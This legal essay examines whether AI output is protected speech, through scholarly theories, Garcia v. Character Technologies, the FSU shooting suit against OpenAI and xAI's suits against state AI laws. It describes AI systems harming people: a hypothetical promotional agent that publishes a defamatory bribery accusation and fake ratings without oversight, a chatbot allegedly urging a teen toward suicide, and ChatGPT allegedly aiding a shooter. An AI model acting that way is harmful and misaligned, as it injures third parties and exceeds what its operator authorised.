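Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, go further than Salib, who is prepared to treat AI output as something very like speech whose speaker happens to lack rights. They say it isn't speech, because nobody intended it. In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), the Supreme Court protected students who wore black armbands to protest against the Vietnam War. The First Amendment doesn't protect scraps of black cloth on a garment factory's floor, even if the cloth is identical. Atkinson and colleagues say the difference is that a person meant something by the armband.

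They conclude that AI users have no right to receive the output, since there is no speech to receive. If a walker finds a profound message about life in the shape of a rock, a city that destroys the rock does not violate the walker's freedom of speech. They add that nobody would claim a constitutional right to listen to a parrot. They reject the comparison with cameras because a camera records what its owner points it at, while the link between a prompt and an answer is much looser. For example, nobody at Google expected its search engine to recommend glue for keeping cheese on a pizza.

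Atkinson and colleagues support this with a list of things that models supposedly cannot do, such as make significant innovations. Parts of the list are now out of date, but their argument doesn't depend on it, since a machine could discover a great deal without intending to communicate anything. They limit their claim to large general-purpose models and concede that protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs a model towards a particular output. Like Salib, they accept that what a person then does with the output can be protected speech.

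Oddly, the more radical theory may leave the government with more to prove. Atkinson and colleagues propose a weak form of intermediate scrutiny because restricting AI output can affect what people go on to say. Salib does grant listeners an interest in the output, but would let the government override it for any legitimate and genuine reason.

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, answers such sceptics on behalf of readers. He wrote the essay in April 2026, while at the think tank TechFreedom. He tells readers that restrictions on AI speech are "attacks on *you*", because they assume that citizens can't be trusted to weigh ideas for themselves. He cites decisions that protected people's access to social media, leaflets at the door, foreign propaganda in the post and obscene films at home. He says AI companies have editorial rights too, but that readers who dislike big companies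 can set those aside. He also thinks that calling a model a product doesn't help the sceptics, because books and films are products too.

Barthold warns that if the First Amendment doesn't protect AI output, "*all bets are off*", and a hostile government could order models to stay silent about Gaza or the horrors of slavery. This overstates what the sceptics propose, because Salib and Atkinson's group would keep some judicial review. But the danger is real under Salib's test. He takes it from a case in which the Supreme Court let the government apply a law aimed at advocates of communism, and he says he is unsure whether a law against bigoted AI output would survive. A judge who read that case as broadly as Salib thinks possible might have trouble striking down an order about Gaza.

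The choice of theory could decide whether more ordinary laws survive. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* quotes Barthold as saying that bans on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on expert advice from AI would fail strict scrutiny. Under Salib's test, a state would probably need to show little more than a genuine concern for children's safety.

### Can there be a right to listen without a human speaker?

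The sceptics disagree among themselves about listeners' rights. Salib accepts that listeners have a constitutional interest in speech whose speaker has no rights. In a footnote he goes further and says that the First Amendment protects, if only weakly, a right to receive information that no identifiable speaker is trying to supply. He therefore disagrees with Volokh, Lemley and Henderson about how strong the listener's right is, whereas Atkinson's group denies that the right exists.

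Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's main analogy is with dead authors. Several American courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights, but the First Amendment still protects people who want to read Galileo or Machiavelli. The reply, as with Aristotle, is that these authors had no rights left but were people who wrote in order to be read. The foreign propagandists in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* were also people who wrote to be read. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* makes the same point with a falling tree, whose crash doesn't become speech just because someone hears it.

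Unlike a crash, though, a page of text contains claims. Suppose the police seize leaflets accusing the mayor of corruption, and it later turns out that an AI system wrote them. The residents have lost the same information as if a person had written the leaflets, and the police had the same motive. If the residents' rights depended on who wrote a text, officials could suppress it first and investigate its origins afterwards. This would matter a good deal in practice because people often can't tell AI text from human writing.

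The sceptics can fairly answer that courts routinely decide cases on hidden facts, and that without some limit the First Amendment would cover thermostats. The government's reason for acting may be a better limit than human authorship. A city that clears away the walker's rock to build a road is not censoring anyone, but it arguably would be if it removed the rock because residents had started to see the mayor's disgrace in its shape, even though the rock carried no one's message. By this standard, a law that restricts AI text because of the ideas readers might take from it would infringe a right of those readers, while a law aimed at spam or fraud usually would not.

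No court is obliged to accept this. Atkinson and colleagues note that no binding American decision protects anything made without a human's significant and intentional involvement. Every listener case that Volokh, Lemley and Henderson rely on, or that Barthold relies on, involved human speakers.

If the right does exist, its strength depends on which precedents a court follows. Salib relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at Stanford, and the government refused him a visa under a law that excluded advocates of communism. The Supreme Court held that Mandel had no right to enter. It accepted that the academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him but ruled against them because the government had given a legitimate and genuine reason for the refusal. Salib concludes that when a speaker has no speech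 rights, a listener's right requires only that the government give a reason of this kind.

Sunstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, likewise considers how AI restrictions affect human speakers and listeners, but Salib reports that Sunstein sees *Mandel* as a very narrow case about immigration. Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), where the Supreme Court stopped the government from deporting a foreign union organiser over his communist associations. Salib argues that since both cases involved immigration, the difference must be that the organiser was already in the United States and had speech rights of his own. He also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), where the Court let California stop journalists from choosing particular prisoners to interview.

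Salib's reading is possible, but his examples are not very representative. Courts have long given the government more freedom to keep a foreigner out than to deport one already living in the country, which could explain the difference between *Mandel* and *Bridges* without any theory of listening. Judges also defer to officials in prison cases. *Lamont* concerned people receiving mail at home, which is closer to reading a chatbot's answer, and the listeners won. Salib says in a footnote that *Lamont* was really about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. The Court did worry about that, but if the addressees had no substantial right to the mail, it is hard to see why making them ask for it would have violated the First Amendment.

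Lawrence Lessig, another sceptic, points to *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), in which a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain noncitizens even though American voters might have wanted to hear from them. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson answer that *Bluman* rests on special rules for foreigners' participation in elections and leaves *Lamont* intact.

The Court has also limited who can bring a listener's claim. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts. They argued, among other things, that the removals had violated their right to listen to others. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let every user sue over the censorship of anyone whose posts interested them. She wrote that the Court had recognised an injury to a listener only where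 the listener had a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". Her main example was *Mandel*, in which the academics had invited the man they wanted to hear.

It is safer to read *Murthy* as a ruling about standing, meaning who may bring a case in federal court, than as weakening the listener's right in general. It doesn't decide what the First Amendment covers. A person who talks to a chatbot every day and would lose access to it under a new law has a very direct connection to the source. But a member of the public who just thinks more AI-written posts should be available probably could not sue. Sceptics can also respond to the phrase "connection to the speaker" by asking who the speaker is.

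### Other ways of putting the legal question

In *Constructing AI Speech* (2024), Margot Kaminski, who co-wrote the 2017 article, and Meg Leta Jones argued that this puzzle comes partly from the branch of law people choose to apply. First Amendment law is about speech and speakers, so it is hard to apply to a system that has no human intent. Consumer protection law deals with businesses and their customers, and risk regulation deals with complex systems that can hurt people. Neither requires anyone to establish what the machine meant. Kaminski and Jones see this as evidence that law helps determine what a technology is, whereas people more often assume that new technology disrupts the law. Their approach makes the question of intent seem less fundamental, but it does not remove the question from American courts. If a consumer protection agency orders a company to change its model's output,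 the company can still raise the First Amendment, and the court must then decide whether it applies.

International human rights law avoids some of the difficulty because its text separates the freedom to seek and receive information from the freedom to impart it. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, argues that people's right to seek and receive information "of any kind" includes the output of generative AI, and that the right to impart it belongs to human speakers who share the output as part of their own speech. The Future of Free Speech (2023) reports a similar view from Joan Barata, a specialist in platform regulation. He thought the treaty most likely protects information regardless of how it was created, though he called the subject unexplored.

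Aswad argues that a government that restricts AI output must therefore satisfy the treaty's conditions, whether or not anyone can identify a speaker. Those conditions apply to all expression, so a court following her approach would not have to choose at the outset between a test that almost no restriction passes and a very lenient one, as an American court might.

Aswad also holds that companies offering general-purpose AI services should respect freedom of expression. This responsibility comes from international standards for business and is weaker than a legal duty. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) acknowledges that the treaty does not apply directly to private companies, but uses it as a benchmark and finds that the content policies of the chatbots it studied fell short.

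### The novelist's agent under both theories

The novelist in the earlier example told an agent to "promote my book", and the agent accused a hostile reviewer of taking bribes. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson had chatbots in mind, and their theory works best when the same person asks for the text, reads it and decides whether to publish it. The novelist only gave a three-word instruction. The comparison with a camera fits especially poorly, because a person who films an arrest watches the footage and chooses to post it, whereas the agent wrote the accusation and published it before anyone had read it.

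*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) objects that denying protection to AI output ignores human agency. That objection is fair for someone who spends an evening drafting an essay with a chatbot, but it is weaker for the novelist, who exercised much less agency.

The forum's readers still have a claim, but a different kind of claim, because they are strangers who came across the post without asking the agent for anything. A regular on the forum who follows the agent's posts might have the connection that *Murthy* requires, but a casual visitor might not. The claim also needs a human audience. If the agent posts 500 five-star ratings meant only to move the book up a shop's automated rankings, there may be no listener whose rights the law could protect.

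Salib's theory seems to fit the accusation very well. The novelist neither thought of the accusation nor adopted it, and no engineer at the developer had heard of the reviewer. But the theory is weaker for anything else the agent wrote. Suppose it also published forty posts praising the novel. Salib accepts that a person can speak through a simple Twitter bot if they choose a narrow message, such as that Donald Trump is great, and then make sure the bot sticks to it. The novelist chose one subject and one side of it. Unlike Amber and Betty, who were having a conversation, the novelist was sending out a representative, and people commonly speak through representatives whose exact words they haven't seen. The comparison is imperfect because a human press officer has speech rights too. Still, Salib's premise that a model's output may be about anything describes a general chatbot better than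 an agent with a single job. Atkinson and colleagues' concession about more directed output supports this distinction.

Agents also complicate Salib's distinction between producing a text and adopting it. He could say that a safety law stops only the production of dangerous text and leaves people free to publish whatever a model has already given them. But an agent produces and publishes in one step, so a law against its posts also restricts publication. Salib's account does not settle what happens if the novelist finds the accusation the next morning and leaves it up.

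The legislator's bill would forbid agents to criticise reviewers but let agents praise them. This is an easy case under Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's theory, because the bill would deprive readers of one side of an argument. It is surprisingly difficult under Salib's, because he is unsure how far the government may favour one viewpoint when the speaker has no rights. The first theory gives the more sensible answer here, even for an agent that nobody was supervising.

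To use a speaker's free speech defence against the reviewer, the novelist would have to claim the posted accusation as their own speech. The novelist may not want to, because that comes close to admitting responsibility for it. Developers have the same problem. Atkinson and colleagues observe that no large AI company has claimed its models' output as its own speech, and that Google tells users of its Gemini writing features not to attribute the suggestions to Google.

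## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the shooting suit against OpenAI

A company can defend its chatbot's words without claiming them as its own if a court lets it rely on the rights of the people who read them. Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, tried this when a mother sued it over her son's suicide. Its chatbots only held conversations, so they were not agents, but an agent's developer or operator could try the same defence.

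### Megan Garcia's complaint

Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked for months to one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to the app and fell in love with the character, and that his mental health suffered. Calvert recounts in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that, moments before Setzer killed himself, the character urged him to come home to her.

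Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. She named Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where engineers had first built the underlying model. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and deceptive business practices, but her main theory was that the app was a defective product, partly because it did not verify users' ages.

The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. On such a motion, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law allows the claims. In its motion, quoted in an earlier article from the think tank AEI, the company argued that the chatbots' words did not fall into any category of unprotected speech, such as incitement or obscenity, so every claim had to fail. It said courts had often dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies,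 even over speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide. It added that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive the chatbots' speech.

Garcia replied that the chatbots were machines without sentience, and that the company had to show some intention behind the words. According to the National Constitution Center, the company answered that the output was "pure speech", so the court did not need to look for an intended message. Courts generally do treat ordinary words this way, and ask about intent mainly when someone claims that conduct, such as burning a flag, is expressive. But they can skip the question for words because a person has nearly always written them.

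### Third-party standing

On May 21, 2025, Conway made two rulings on the First Amendment, both described in Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The first was that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' output.

People can ordinarily go to court only over their own rights, but third-party standing lets a litigant assert someone else's. Courts usually ask whether the litigant has a close relationship with the people whose rights are at stake and whether something hinders them from suing for themselves. Businesses have often qualified on behalf of their customers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let an Oklahoma beer seller argue that the state discriminated against young men by setting a higher minimum age for them to buy beer than for young women. The seller was losing sales, which gave it a strong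 reason to argue the point well. Courts are more lenient in free speech cases, because people who fear punishment for speaking may keep quiet instead of suing. FIRE (2025), which filed a brief in Garcia's case, notes that Conway acknowledged this.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* and the Virginia pharmacy case, the listeners sued for themselves, but no Character.AI user had to do so in *Garcia*. This makes some sense, because Garcia's victory might have changed the app for everybody, including people who enjoyed it and had no say in her lawsuit.

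### What Conway left undecided

Conway then wrote that she was "not prepared" to call the chatbots' output speech "at this stage". In a sentence that critics have quoted ever since, she said the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are ...". The company had compared its chatbots to video games, which the First Amendment covers, but Conway replied that it needed to show how the two were alike, not just assert it. She also cited Justice Barrett's question in *Moody v. NetChoice* about owners who leave a decision to an AI tool, and thought Character.AI's output looked more like that situation.

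Dobson Santiago remarks in *The Listener's First Amendment* that the company had standing to assert a right to receive speech, even though the court would not yet call the chatbot's output speech. The two conclusions are consistent because standing only determines who may make an argument. The Supreme Court could have let the beer seller argue for the young men and still ruled against them.

The second ruling was provisional because Conway only refused to end the case early and did not hold that the output was not speech. The company could have raised the First Amendment again at summary judgment, after the parties had exchanged evidence, when a judge decides whether there is a factual dispute for a jury to resolve. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the defence lawyers to read "at this stage" as an invitation to try to change her mind.

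Character Technologies relied on the rights of human users, but some accounts of the case go further than Conway did. According to Akin's headline, she denied free speech rights to a chatbot, and Navaroli writes that the companies in these lawsuits claimed rights for a "nonhuman speaker". Conway did add a footnote saying that a chatbot is not a person and the Bill of Rights does not protect it, but FIRE knew of no party in any case who had argued otherwise, and Goldman called the footnote a strawman.

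### The critics

The company asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately. A defendant in federal court usually has to wait until the case ends to appeal, but a judge can send an important and debatable legal question to the appeals court early if the answer might shorten the case. The civil liberties groups FIRE, CDT and EFF supported the request, the last two in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

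FIRE argued that arranging words into intelligible messages is speech, no matter whose rights are at stake. Like Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, it stressed the choices developers make in training a model and users make in prompting it. FIRE therefore thought Conway had misused Barrett's concurrence, because people who train a model to judge things as they want haven't simply given it control. EFF similarly complains that people who see a chatbot as a thinking robot overlook the human choices behind its words.

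Those choices influence a chatbot's words but don't determine them, a difficulty that Salib and other sceptics have emphasised. FIRE's point about users is stronger here than it would be for most chatbots, because Character.AI users help make up a story. FIRE compared Setzer's conversations to choose-your-own-adventure fan fiction, or to talking with an actor dressed as Daenerys Targaryen. The actor comparison captures the audience's experience quite well, but it is less helpful for deciding whether anyone was speaking, because an actor chooses each line or gets it from a writer.

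Calvert's criticism in his AEI article is more precise. Barrett was asking whether a platform makes an editorial choice when software sorts posts that other people wrote. Character.AI generated new text, and the rights at issue were those of the users who received it, so it did not matter whether anyone at the company had made an editorial choice. This seems right, because Conway needed to know whether a right to receive information requires a human speaker, and Barrett's concurrence does not address that.

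Calvert would answer the question with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court said that games communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters and dialogue, and that it did not matter that players influence the plot, because readers of choose-your-own-adventure books do too. But nobody wrote the Daenerys character's replies in advance, as an author does with every branch of such a book.

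FIRE also argued that if a chatbot's output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone. Several people have sued AI companies over false statements by chatbots, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* a Georgia judge had applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT two days before Conway's order. FIRE's argument is not conclusive, because a judge could hold that a text is a false statement under a state's defamation law and also that the First Amendment does not cover it.

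FIRE wanted an early appeal partly because first rulings tend to last. As an example, it cited a 1997 decision involving America Online that hundreds of courts followed when interpreting the federal law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts.

### The case for waiting

Conway's best defence is that the company had asked her to dismiss the whole case before anyone had examined how the app worked. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had filed a brief for youth groups urging her to let the parties develop a factual record first. Evidence might have shown, for example, how much of the Daenerys character the company had scripted and how much it had left to the model. That would matter a good deal if the company were claiming the words as its own message, but it matters less to a claim about listeners' rights. FIRE reasonably argued that an appeals court could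 have decided the legal question without studying the record.

Other defenders of the ruling, including Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project represented Garcia, think the output is not speech at all. Navaroli, who quotes Jain, also describes a "speech certainty" test proposed by Stanford law graduates, under which something is speech only if the speaker knows what they said when they said it. A company that learns of a chatbot's reply only after the user has read it would fail this test. But the test concerns speakers, so it does not settle the claim Character Technologies made, which was about readers' rights.

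### Defective design and harmful ideas

Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let nearly all the others proceed. The most important remaining claim was product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Garcia's lawyers called it the core of the case in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025).

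Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, but they disagree about whether apps are products. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. A claim about missing age checks could therefore survive even if a higher court later held that every word the chatbot wrote was speech.

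Dobson Santiago illustrates the distinction with a lawnmower that has no blade guard, which is defective whatever it communicates. He also cites a lawsuit against Omegle, a website that randomly paired strangers, including minors with adults, for conversations. A federal court in Oregon let the design claims proceed because the alleged defect was in the matching and existed before anyone said anything. That case concerned the statute on websites' liability rather than the First Amendment, but the same reasoning applies to both.

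Goldman considers the distinction nonsensical. He argues that an app's design is part of what its developer expresses, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He and FIRE both cite *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which an Illinois federal judge rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The plaintiffs said the companies could fix the defects without changing any content. The judge compared this to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers on the grounds that moving a chapter heading doesn't change the words.

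Goldman also argued that an app without age checks cannot be defective, because the government may not force websites to check ages. That argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages, although it does not follow that a state could demand the same of every chatbot.

One way to test a claimed defect is to ask what the company would have to change to fix it. An age check would leave adults' conversations unchanged. A warning to parents would add the company's words without removing any of the chatbot's. But if the defect is that the character professed love to a lonely boy, the only remedy is for it to stop writing such things, which makes the supposed design rule a rule about content. Dobson Santiago concedes that the distinction between design and content is hardest to apply in cases like this, which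 matter most.

Garcia's deceptive-practices claim shows that a claim about content may still succeed. The deceptive-practices claim relied partly on characters that insisted they were real people and others that carried labels such as "Therapist". Goldman sees these as part of the fiction. But a state can punish a false claim to professional qualifications much more easily than a declaration of love, and might be able to do so even if the First Amendment covers the output.

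Agents offer clearer examples of defective design than chatbots do. Suppose a developer sold the novelist an agent with no setting that let its operator read posts before they went up. The lack of that setting would be a defect like the missing blade guard, because adding it would not dictate what any post said.

### The settlement and the later cases

Garcia's case ended without a trial or an appeal. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026, she had reached an agreement with all the defendants. The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other judges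 may still follow Conway's order, but they are not bound by it.

Most later American rulings have been about procedure. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the dispute was over the suit's overlap with the state cases, so the judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT's output is speech.

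A German court addressed the question more directly in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false information in the AI summaries above its search results. In a passage quoted by Navaroli, the court described the text as the result of an algorithm and not the expression of anyone's conviction. American judges need not defer to this ruling, and Germany has no First Amendment. But it is one example of a court holding a company responsible for text that the court treated as nobody's opinion.

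### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, in May 2026. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT advised Ikner on the timing, location and weapon (KSL, *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says ChatGPT gave him publicly available information. A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

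In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, Joshi told the court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

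The court may never reach the First Amendment. Under tort law, the negligence claims fail if OpenAI owed the injured no duty of care, whether or not ChatGPT's answers are speech. The day after Conway's order in Garcia's case, Bambauer discussed duty and free speech together in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* and called the order an important opinion. Conway had found a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. FIRE, by contrast, cites a 1979 Florida case in which a federal court refused to hold television networks liable after a boy allegedly became addicted to televised violence and copied it. OpenAI's argument is harder to make than the networks', because a broadcaster learns nothing about its individual viewers, while the suspect typed his questions into ChatGPT.

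If the court reaches the First Amendment, much will depend on which of Joshi's complaints it considers. According to PBS News, one is that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when the police might need to investigate. This fits her word "conduct" fairly well, because it concerns what OpenAI does with a conversation and would not require ChatGPT to change its answers. Her complaint about the answers themselves is more difficult, because a student who wants a quiet lunch might also ask when the student union is busiest, as the suspect allegedly did.

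American law allows some lawsuits over instructions for crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and a court would struggle to infer such an intention from a model that answers questions from anyone.

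### When a company's interests and its users' diverge

Goldman explains why a company might rely on its users' rights instead of its own. By doing so, Character Technologies avoided saying whether it was publishing the chatbots' words, so it could still deny being their publisher if somebody sued it for defamation. It also avoided the question of who creates a chatbot's text. But Goldman thinks it gave up some of its strongest arguments, which concern a company's own right to publish.

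A company that invokes its users' rights may defend things those users do not want. Setzer was a user, so Character Technologies was invoking users' rights against the estate of one of them. Goldman disliked Conway's ruling but admitted that he was extremely uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive speech when the listener was allegedly addicted to it. The company can reply that millions of others use the app without harm. But Garcia also alleged that the company earned subscription fees and collected her son's personal data, which it used to hold his attention. A business that profits from long conversations has a reason to defend features that some of its users would be better off without.

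In the Florida State University case, the alleged gunman was the user who received the disputed answers, and the people who died had not asked ChatGPT for anything. OpenAI would do better to speak for its other users, who might reasonably object to a chatbot that refuses innocent questions or reports users to the police. Their interest in privacy is real, but OpenAI is not always well placed to defend it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended his account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept it blocked and ordered OpenAI to give the woman's lawyers his chat logs. He probably could not have relied on OpenAI to argue for his right to receive ChatGPT's answers.

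Courts sometimes refuse to let one person assert another's rights when their interests may conflict. Partly for this reason, the Supreme Court held in *Elk Grove v. Newdow* (2004) that a father lacked standing to challenge the Pledge of Allegiance at his daughter's school. The novelist whose agent accused a reviewer of taking bribes could face the same objection. If the reviewer sued, the novelist might invoke the right of the forum's readers to see the accusation. But those readers are not the novelist's customers in the way that beer drinkers are a beer seller's. They also want to know whether the accusation is true, while the novelist wants to sell books and has never checked it.

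## xAI's suits against the Colorado and Minnesota AI laws

Character Technologies and OpenAI raised free speech only after being sued, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has used it to attack laws. In 2026 it asked federal courts to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems and a Minnesota law on fake nude images, before either state had enforced its law against the company. A developer that sues this early can much more easily claim its model's output as its own speech, because it can discuss the output in general without having to defend any particular thing the model wrote.

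### Colorado's SB 24-205

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024 and later postponed its planned start to June 30, 2026. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about matters such as jobs, education, loans and health care. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination and disclose how they evaluated and reduced these risks. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or age. Because the definition included impact, it could cover a hiring system that unintentionally turned down far more women than men. The law made an exception for systems that widen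 a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. Its First Amendment case had three parts, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The company argued that the law compelled speech, that it discriminated by content and viewpoint, and that it burdened the speech of people who use xAI's products. (The complaint also raised other constitutional claims, including one that the law was too vague.)

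Compelled speech is a legal duty to say something one would not otherwise say. xAI argued that it would have to retrain or constrain its language model, Grok, until its answers suited Colorado's views on fairness. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that the company called developing a model an "expressive act". xAI relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* and on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites whose message she disagreed with. KYGO, a Denver radio station, quoted xAI as writing that "Colorado cannot alter xAI's message". Atkinson and colleagues had observed in 2025 that no large AI company claimed its model's output as its own speech, but xAI now came very close to making that claim.

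The disclosure duties compel speech more literally, because xAI's employees would have to write the disclosures. A court could therefore consider this claim without deciding whether Grok's answers are anyone's speech. But courts often let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell. xAI had already sued California over a law requiring developers to publish information about their training data, and a district judge had refused to block that law while the case continued.

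xAI's viewpoint claim concerned the Colorado law's exception for diversity. In xAI's view, Colorado was punishing one side of a political argument and sparing the other. But the exception was about whom a system helps to recruit, and a chatbot would not have broken the law just by arguing against diversity programmes.

### The Justice Department and the replacement law

On April 24 the US Justice Department joined the lawsuit on xAI's side, arguing only that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said the law compelled discrimination, because developers would have to take account of race and sex to even out their systems' results, and that the diversity exception authorised it. The department did not argue that Grok's output is speech. Whatever its reason, this omission suited the government, because the Federal Trade Commission would soon propose to police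 the accuracy of AI systems' answers, which is harder if those answers are protected speech.

Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause in enforcement. Both sides had asked for one because legislators seemed likely to change the law. Colorado may not penalise or investigate alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days to make that request after the state adopts final rules under SB 24-205 or any law that replaces it. Chung did not rule on xAI's constitutional arguments.

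According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), a new law, SB 26-189, replaced Colorado's original AI law on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains that the new law instead applies the state's existing discrimination laws to automated decisions. Companies must tell people when they use automated decision systems and must offer human review to anyone who receives an adverse decision. Developers must still tell the companies that use their systems about harmful uses, limitations and the kinds of training data used.

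xAI's argument about disclosure therefore still has a target, but its argument that Colorado would rewrite Grok's message has become much weaker. The Federal Trade Commission nevertheless objected that liability under the new law could still press developers to alter their models' outputs. The lawsuit was continuing in early October, when Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the rules on October 26. The court does not seem to have ruled on an injunction by early December.

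### The parade in Hurley

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published the most developed defence of xAI's claim to have its own message. In *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2026) argues that a developer makes expressive decisions when it picks training data, weights different kinds of information and restricts what a model may write. He compares these decisions to those of a newspaper's editorial board.

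Inserra relies on *Hurley*, the St Patrick's Day parade case. He thinks an AI system combines many voices much as the parade did, and he points out that Massachusetts, like Colorado, was applying an antidiscrimination law.

*Hurley* helps xAI by answering the objection that Grok has no single point of view. It is less helpful on authorship, because each group in the parade included people with something to say and the organisers knew which group they were turning away, while nobody at xAI has seen most of what Grok writes. *303 Creative* has a similar gap, because Colorado conceded in that case that the web designer's work was expressive and has not conceded this about Grok.

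The other difficulty is that SB 24-205 dealt with AI systems that influence decisions such as whether to approve a mortgage, though Inserra writes as if Colorado would punish AI tools for generating disfavoured opinions. In *Hurley* the Court objected to Massachusetts using its discrimination law to change what a parade expressed, but not to the law's ordinary use against businesses. If someone asks Grok for an essay on diversity, the answer is at least comparable to a parade. But if a bank has Grok score mortgage applicants, the score is part of a lending decision, and a bank can't defend discriminatory lending on the ground that it put its decisions in writing.

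xAI's best response is that one model does both jobs. A developer that retrains Grok to score applicants differently might also change its essays. This could well be true, but it depends on how xAI trains the model and on whether it could adjust the scoring separately, and no court has examined either.

### Minnesota's HF 1606

Minnesota's law is narrower and its penalties are much higher. HF 1606 bars website operators, software developers and others from letting people use "nudification" technology. Nudifying means altering or generating a picture or video of an identifiable person to show an intimate part the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it is the depicted person's. The law does not apply when a person contributes substantial technical or artistic skill, for instance by editing a photograph by hand. A company can owe up to $500,000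 for a violation, and victims can sue for damages.

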